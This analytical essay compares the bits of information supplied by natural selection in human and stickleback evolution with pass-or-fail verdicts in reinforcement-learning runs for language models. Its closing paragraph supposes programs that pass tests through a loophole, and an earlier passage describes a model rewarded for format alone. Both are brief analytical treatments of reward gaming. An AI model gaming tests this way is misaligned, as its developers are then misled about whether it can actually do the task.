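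An error in Worden's speed limit would affect recent evolution's share of the total less than the absolute amount. Recombination can let a population adapt much faster than the limit, but it could have done so throughout animal history as well as in the last 2 million years. If the rate was the same in both periods, recent evolution would still have contributed 0.08% of the total. But at 600 bits per generation, with a tenth going to the brain, 80,000 generations could add up to 4.8 million bits of new brain design instead of 8,000.

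The percentage is also weak because it depends on the assumption that information accumulates at a steady rate. At 600 bits per generation, 100 million generations would supply 60 billion bits, ten times what the human genome can hold. Much of the older information must then have been lost or replaced, so recent changes could make up a larger share of what remains. Worden's estimate also uses the same share of selection for the brain in both periods, although selection may well have concentrated on the brain while it was growing rapidly.

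Worden then applies the limit to language. Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues proposed in 2014 that language emerged in a single rapid event within the last 200,000 years, when humans acquired "merge", an operation that combines expressions into larger ones and so allows an unlimited number of sentences. Worden supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new design. In a breeding population of about 2¹³ people, the chance that anyone would have all 24 bits is 2⁻¹¹.

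Worden says that an account of evolution can safely be dismissed if it requires an event with a probability below one in a billion. But 2⁻¹¹ is about one in 2,000, and that is the chance for a single generation, while 200,000 years contain 8,000 generations. If everyone born in that time had an independent chance of carrying the right combination, about four people would have had it. This estimate is too high because children mostly inherit their parents' genes instead of drawing new ones at random, but the calculation doesn't rule the proposal out.

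Worden also considers that merge may have needed fewer than 24 bits, which he thinks would be remarkably little for something so important. His speed limit does not support this judgment, which rests on an intuition about how much a few bits can do. He prefers an account in which language developed over up to 2 million years and reused abilities that primates already had. In this account, language developed because people who displayed their intelligence through speech had more success with mates and allies.

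Tim Tyler, in *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, calls Worden's conclusions about language "highly dubious". He objects to the claim that an inborn mechanism for learning language had no time to evolve after the split from chimpanzees. He also says Worden ignores cultural inheritance and trial and error within an organism's lifetime. Those omissions don't refute a limit on genetic information, but they mean the limit covers only part of the difference between human and chimpanzee thinking, because children also acquire words, tools and methods that no genome contains.

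### Episodes in published training runs

For reinforcement learning, the corresponding limit is the number of episodes multiplied by one bit per verdict. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 10,400 updates of 512 episodes each for R1-Zero, which gives a limit of 5.3 million bits.

However, the reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for the right answer and one for the right format. If each was pass or fail, the sum could take three values, which raises the limit to 1.6 bits per episode and 8.4 million bits in total. The format score probably added little once the model had learned the format. A more realistic total may be below 5.3 million bits, since the run would have supplied 2.1 million at the 0.4 bits per episode implied by the pass rates in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*.

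The verdicts also could not provide more information about the answers than the answer key contains. The run made 1.6 passes through its training questions, which implies about 208,000 questions with 26 attempts at each. If every answer were a whole number below 1,000, the key would contain about 2 million bits.

R1-Zero dates from the start of 2025, but later published runs did not necessarily use more episodes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 updates. With the paper's standard batch of 768 attempts, that makes 5.7 million episodes, or 14 million if the long run used a batch 2.5 times larger, which was also tested. The standard training set had only about 52,000 questions, so 5.7 million episodes would mean about 109 attempts at each. An answer key with three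 digits per question would hold 520,000 bits, a quarter as much as for R1-Zero, despite the larger number of episodes.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model with 397 billion parameters that learned to operate computer programs. Its training used 1,000 updates, each based on up to 2,048 attempts, for a total of up to about 2 million attempts. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics questions that trained for 6,000 updates on two graphics processors. If its batch sizes are measured in individual answers, training used between 1 and 2 million answers in total.

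| Training run | Episodes | How certain the count is |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 5.3 million | Follows from the published settings |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 5.7 million | Assumes the standard batch size |
| *Qwen-CUA* | Up to 2.0 million | Follows from the published settings |
| *Aryabhata 2* | 1.0–2.0 million | Assumes that batches count answers |

The number of episodes is a poor measure of a run's scale. Qwen-CUA and Aryabhata 2 have similar counts, but a Qwen-CUA episode could involve up to 100 turns of 2,048 tokens, while an Aryabhata 2 episode was limited to about 4,000 tokens. Qwen-CUA could therefore use up to 50 times as many tokens to get a single verdict at the end of an episode.

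Episode counts are also becoming a less complete measure of what a model learns after pre-training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which covers a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes separate stages of reinforcement learning for automatically checked tasks, software engineering and human preferences, and preference scores can take more than two values. The main reinforcement-learning stages in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) use batches of 8,192 with 16 attempts per question. If those batches count attempts, 650 updates would include as many attempts as R1-Zero's entire run.

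After this stage, more than ten specialised teacher models assess Nemotron 3 Ultra's answers token by token, and it learns to match their probabilities. Because it gets feedback on every token, and an answer can be up to 192,000 tokens long, the limit of one bit per episode no longer applies. Some of the teachers learned from pass-or-fail rewards themselves. NVIDIA's software-engineering teacher, for instance, got one reward per attempt, for whether its changes to a program passed hidden tests. Part of what the final model learns from each token therefore comes from the pass-or-fail rewards its teachers received.

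### Closed models

Developers of leading closed models do not publish episode counts. Toby Ord, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that they don't usually publish the number of tokens per episode either, so outsiders can't work out the count from the computing used.

The limit for a closed model can still be estimated roughly. Khatri and colleagues report that the computing OpenAI used for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold from its model o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4. A closed model might have used 100 times as much computing as R1-Zero, equivalent to two tenfold increases. If each episode used as much computing as one of R1-Zero's, the model would have had about 530 million episodes. If each used 100 times as much, because the tasks are longer or the model is larger, it would have had 5.3 million. At one bit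 per episode, the limit is between about 5 million and 500 million bits. Both ends depend on the assumed hundredfold increase in total computing, which could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

### Which total is larger?

Whether R1-Zero's training run supplied more information than 7 million years of human evolution seems to depend on which estimate of evolution's rate is used. The run's limit of 5.3 million bits is 400 times the human total at Haldane's rate, 66 times the total at Kimura's, and 19 times the total at one bit per generation, but only about a thirtieth of the 168 million bits that the limit based on population size allows.

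Most of this disagreement comes from comparing a figure per round with a figure per trial. Applying the same rule to both removes the reversal:

| Rule applied to both | Human line | R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per round | 280,000 bits | 10,400 bits | 27 |
| Ceiling summed over trials | 168 million bits | 5.3 million bits | 32 |

The human line comes out ahead by a factor of about 30 under both rules. Under the first, this is because it had more rounds. Under the second, it had about 2.8 billion individual lives to R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes, but selection supplied only 0.06 bits per life, compared with up to one bit per episode. Selection would have to be very weak to reverse the order. The 600 bits per generation assume that people's expected numbers of offspring varied by about 20% of the average, and the two ceilings would be equal if the variation were about 4%.

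It is less certain which process actually stored more, since either can store far less than its ceiling. Based on the genomic evidence, the human line would have stored more than 5.3 million bits if selection fixed more than about 2–4% of the single-letter changes in that line. The verdicts could have supplied the model with at most 5.3 million bits, and the experiments with tiny adapters suggest that a model can make large gains while storing much less. A closed model with 500 million episodes would have a higher ceiling than the human line, but only if its episodes were as cheap as those of early 2025 and each supplied about a third of a bit.

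## What a small number of bits can and cannot change

The effect of a bit depends on what the genome or model already contains, so these totals do not show how much either can change. Twenty bits can pick one behaviour out of a million that a model can already produce, but they cannot specify a long procedure that nothing in the model makes likely.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. If it passes the whole task with probability *p*, making it succeed every time takes a shift of log₂(1/*p*) bits.

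| Chance of getting each step right | Pass rate on the whole task | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | 166 |
| 50% | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 7.6 |
| 99% | 61% | 0.7 |

Every row uses the same procedure and differs only in the model's starting point. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure to track how well models know an artificial language. A sequence of six symbols from an alphabet of 60 takes 35.4 bits to specify before a model has learned anything, and 20.9 bits if the model has narrowed the possibilities to two million equally likely sequences.

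In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular 14-word film quotation. Someone typing letters and spaces at random would need 323 bits to get it right. Qwen2-7B already produced it about 3.5% of the time, so it needed only 4.8 bits. It learned the quotation after about 40 updates without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5%, or 7.6 bits, and never learned it. At that rate it should still succeed about once in 200 attempts, so a longer run or larger batches might have worked.

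### How sticklebacks lost their hind fins

The threespine stickleback is a documented case of a small genetic change with a large effect, whereas Worden's moles, which could regain their eyes through a change in one gene, were a thought experiment. Marine sticklebacks have two spines and a bony girdle in place of ordinary hind fins. More than 100 freshwater populations have reduced or lost this structure, according to *(Non)Parallel developmental mechanisms in vertebrate appendage reduction and loss*.

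The main cause is a change near a gene called *Pitx1*. *Meeting Report*, an account of a 2016 genetics conference, attributes two-thirds of the variation in pelvic size to this part of the genome. The freshwater fish make the same protein from *Pitx1* as marine fish, but they lack an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that switches the gene on in a particular part of the body. *Primer and interviews* describes how David Kingsley's laboratory found deletions there in 9 of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis and in none of 21 with a complete one. When the researchers gave fish from a population with a reduced pelvis a copy of the gene with a 2,500-letter piece of DNA containing the enhancer, the fish grew pelvic structures.

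*The role of gene expression in ecological speciation* reports that the enhancer is 501 letters long. The whole genome has about 460 million letters, so a deletion that starts at a random position has about a one in 920,000 chance of starting inside the enhancer. Specifying this change therefore takes about 20 bits. A change specified by so few bits can remove the whole pelvis because the rest of the genome already makes the pelvis depend on this enhancer.

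The true figure is probably lower, because a deletion that starts outside the enhancer can extend into it. The DNA there also breaks easily, and *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution* gives this as the reason the same loss has happened so often. If a region breaks 32 times as often as average, a deletion there takes 5 fewer bits. *Whole-genome Comparisons Identify Repeated Regulatory Changes Underlying Convergent Appendage Evolution* checked other fish species with a reduced pelvis and found that most had independent deletions removing at least 78 of the enhancer's 500 core letters.

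A population that has deleted the enhancer can't recover it with another 20-bit change of the same kind. Writing 501 specific letters from scratch would take 1,002 bits, though other sequences could probably do the same job, which would lower the figure. Thompson, Capellini and colleagues (2018), in *A novel enhancer near the Pitx1 gene influences development and evolution*, point out that mammals do not share this enhancer's sequence, and they found a different pelvic enhancer near the mouse gene.

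### Few bits, aimed at the task

In July 2026 the machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge used a similar idea to explain why reinforcement learning improves language models so quickly. He had initially accepted Ord's reasoning that reinforcement learning is very inefficient compared with pre-training. But it can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, which pre-training cannot do.

He answers that the two methods supply information about different things. Next-token prediction gives a model information about every token, but most tokens have little to do with whether an answer succeeds. A verdict supplies at most one bit, all of it about success. Morris and colleagues proposed much the same explanation for their results with tiny adapters.

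This would explain why reinforcement learning works well on strong base models and slowly from scratch. A program learning an Atari game from scratch has to use its score to learn both how to interpret the screen and how to play. A pre-trained language model already has most of what it needs, so a few bits can move it to the right behaviour. The argument also explains why developers often add "mid-training", in which a model is trained on next-token prediction using text similar to the tasks ahead. Mid-training raises the pass rate, so the verdicts carry more information, and it leaves fewer bits for reinforcement learning to supply. Millidge also expects the gains to be narrow, because the reward depends only on the training tasks.

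The numbers are consistent with this. Ten updates with R1-Zero's batch size supply up to 5,120 bits. If a model already checks its work in one of every 1,000 answers, and checking is what it needs to succeed, selecting that habit takes only about 10 bits. But Millidge does not estimate how much of the information in pre-training is relevant to any particular task, so we can't use his argument to predict how much faster reinforcement learning should be.

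He also calls the bit in a verdict "all signal", though he says the signal may be very variable. But the update is much noisier than the verdict, because a pass also reinforces tokens that did not affect the result.

### Training on a model's own successes

Millidge's main evidence is that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients. Fine-tuning learns from every token, so he thinks counting bits per token would predict the opposite. But the model wrote those tokens itself, so they give fine-tuning no information advantage.

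*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that fine-tuning a model on its own valid answers moves the weights in the same direction as the simplest policy gradient method with pass-or-fail rewards. So policy gradients, like fine-tuning, reinforce the irrelevant tokens in a successful answer. If one method does better in practice, another difference must explain it, such as learning from failures or how often the model produces new answers.

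*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) provides the most direct support for Millidge's claim. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on puzzles that involve filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers. One set had 100 questions of mixed difficulty, and another had only the 73 that the untrained model sometimes solved. The untrained model scored 67.3% on new puzzles.

| Training method | 100 mixed questions | 73 sometimes-solved questions |
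|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes, sampled once | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning on successes, three rounds of sampling | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 78.8% | 77.8% |

Both methods used 19,200 attempts on the mixed questions. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chaudhry used 27 training runs to find good settings for fine-tuning and a single recipe for GRPO. On a third set, of easy questions, GRPO scored 8.4 points higher even though it processed 12 million tokens and fine-tuning processed 47 million.

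However, only 595 of the 7,961 successful answers to the mixed questions were to hard ones, and GRPO made most of its gains on hard puzzles. A more balanced selection might have narrowed the gap. Sampling in three rounds recovered about 30% of GRPO's advantage on the smaller set, whereas GRPO drew new samples 300 times.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested fine-tuning that also uses new answers throughout training. They trained on about 860,000 mathematics problems and added GRPO's clipping rule. With this setup, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on successes averaged 56.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 27.6% when trained only on successes and 28.4% with GRPO.

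These results count against Millidge's explanation. If irrelevant tokens obscured the signal, training only on successes should have done much worse than GRPO. Instead, it learned faster at first, then slowed down as the model's answers became less varied. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on failures helps by keeping the answers varied. Fine-tuning therefore seems to fall well behind when it keeps reusing old successes, but not necessarily when it gets new ones.

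Fine-tuning also works well once reinforcement learning has found a good behaviour. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), a Qwen model scored 55% on the Countdown number puzzle after fine-tuning on its own correct answers, and about 88% after fine-tuning on answers from a version trained with GRPO. The GRPO version's answers reflect thousands of verdicts that the original model never received, so their text contains new information.

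Millidge suggests, more tentatively, that large pre-trained models are especially sensitive to training on outdated answers. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) found the opposite trend when they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge computer programs. Training on the current model's own answers mattered most for the smallest models and less for larger ones. This is only a partial test, because the models differed in size and the experiment covered one kind of task.

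### What the limit rules out

Suppose a developer tries to teach a model random ten-digit phone numbers using only pass-or-fail rewards. Each number contains 33 bits, so the 5.3 million verdicts in R1-Zero's run could convey at most 160,000 numbers. In practice they would convey none, because a guess is right only once in ten billion attempts, and all 5.3 million verdicts together would carry about 0.02 bits.

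The model needs far fewer attempts if it gets more feedback. If the grader marks each digit separately, ten guesses are enough to find the entire number. If the number appears on a web page that the model opens, the model doesn't need to guess. Clay and colleagues similarly report that models can learn text they almost never produce if the reward measures how close each attempt is to that text.

The limit therefore applies to content that is long, exact and arbitrary, and that the model does not already know and cannot work out or observe. If the model can work out each step of a 10,000-token proof from the one before, reinforcement learning has to supply very little of the proof, despite its length.

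Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that trained models remain within the abilities of their base models. On 100 of Chaudhry's puzzles, the untrained model solved 98% at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved 96–97%. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training mainly helped models solve in one attempt the problems they could already solve within 16. If a model initially solves a problem one time in 16, getting it to succeed every time is a shift of 4 bits.

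In the strongest counterexample, from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model fully solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, then solved all of them after training in stages on similar puzzles. Given those 12,800 failures, its average pass rate before the training was probably below 0.02%, which puts success at least 12 bits away.

Stages help because each step is common enough to turn up by chance, although the whole is not. Worden's sense organ had to evolve in steps of 4 bits for the same reason. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new chains of reasoning in this way from smaller tasks that a model can already do. Adapting in stages still requires all the bits, but they can come from several successes instead of one.

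### What the bits are about

Behaviour can change a lot even when the reward carries no information about the task, as Qwen's gains from random rewards showed. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tested this with ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Training with random rewards raised the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 56% to 87%, about the same as with accurate rewards. On single attempts, the success rate rose from 11% to 30% with random rewards and to 37% with accurate ones. Likewise, sticklebacks would lose their pelvic spines even if the deletion spread by drift alone, which stores no information.

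Even when a reward carries information, it may be information about the wrong thing. Chaudhry trained one model with a reward for stating a final answer, whether or not it was correct. About 77% of the untrained model's answers did this, so each reward could carry about 0.8 bits at first. After training, 99% did. But the model's accuracy, measured with it always choosing its most probable token, fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. This was a single run, so the fall may be due to chance, but the model clearly learned the format without improving its accuracy on this measure.

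Such a mistake can't be detected from the number of bits alone. Suppose 1% of a model's programs solve a task and another 4% pass the tests through a loophole. Keeping only the programs that pass shifts the distribution by 4.3 bits, but four in five of those kept use the loophole. If the developer closes the loophole, the shift rises to 6.6 bits and every remaining program solves the task.
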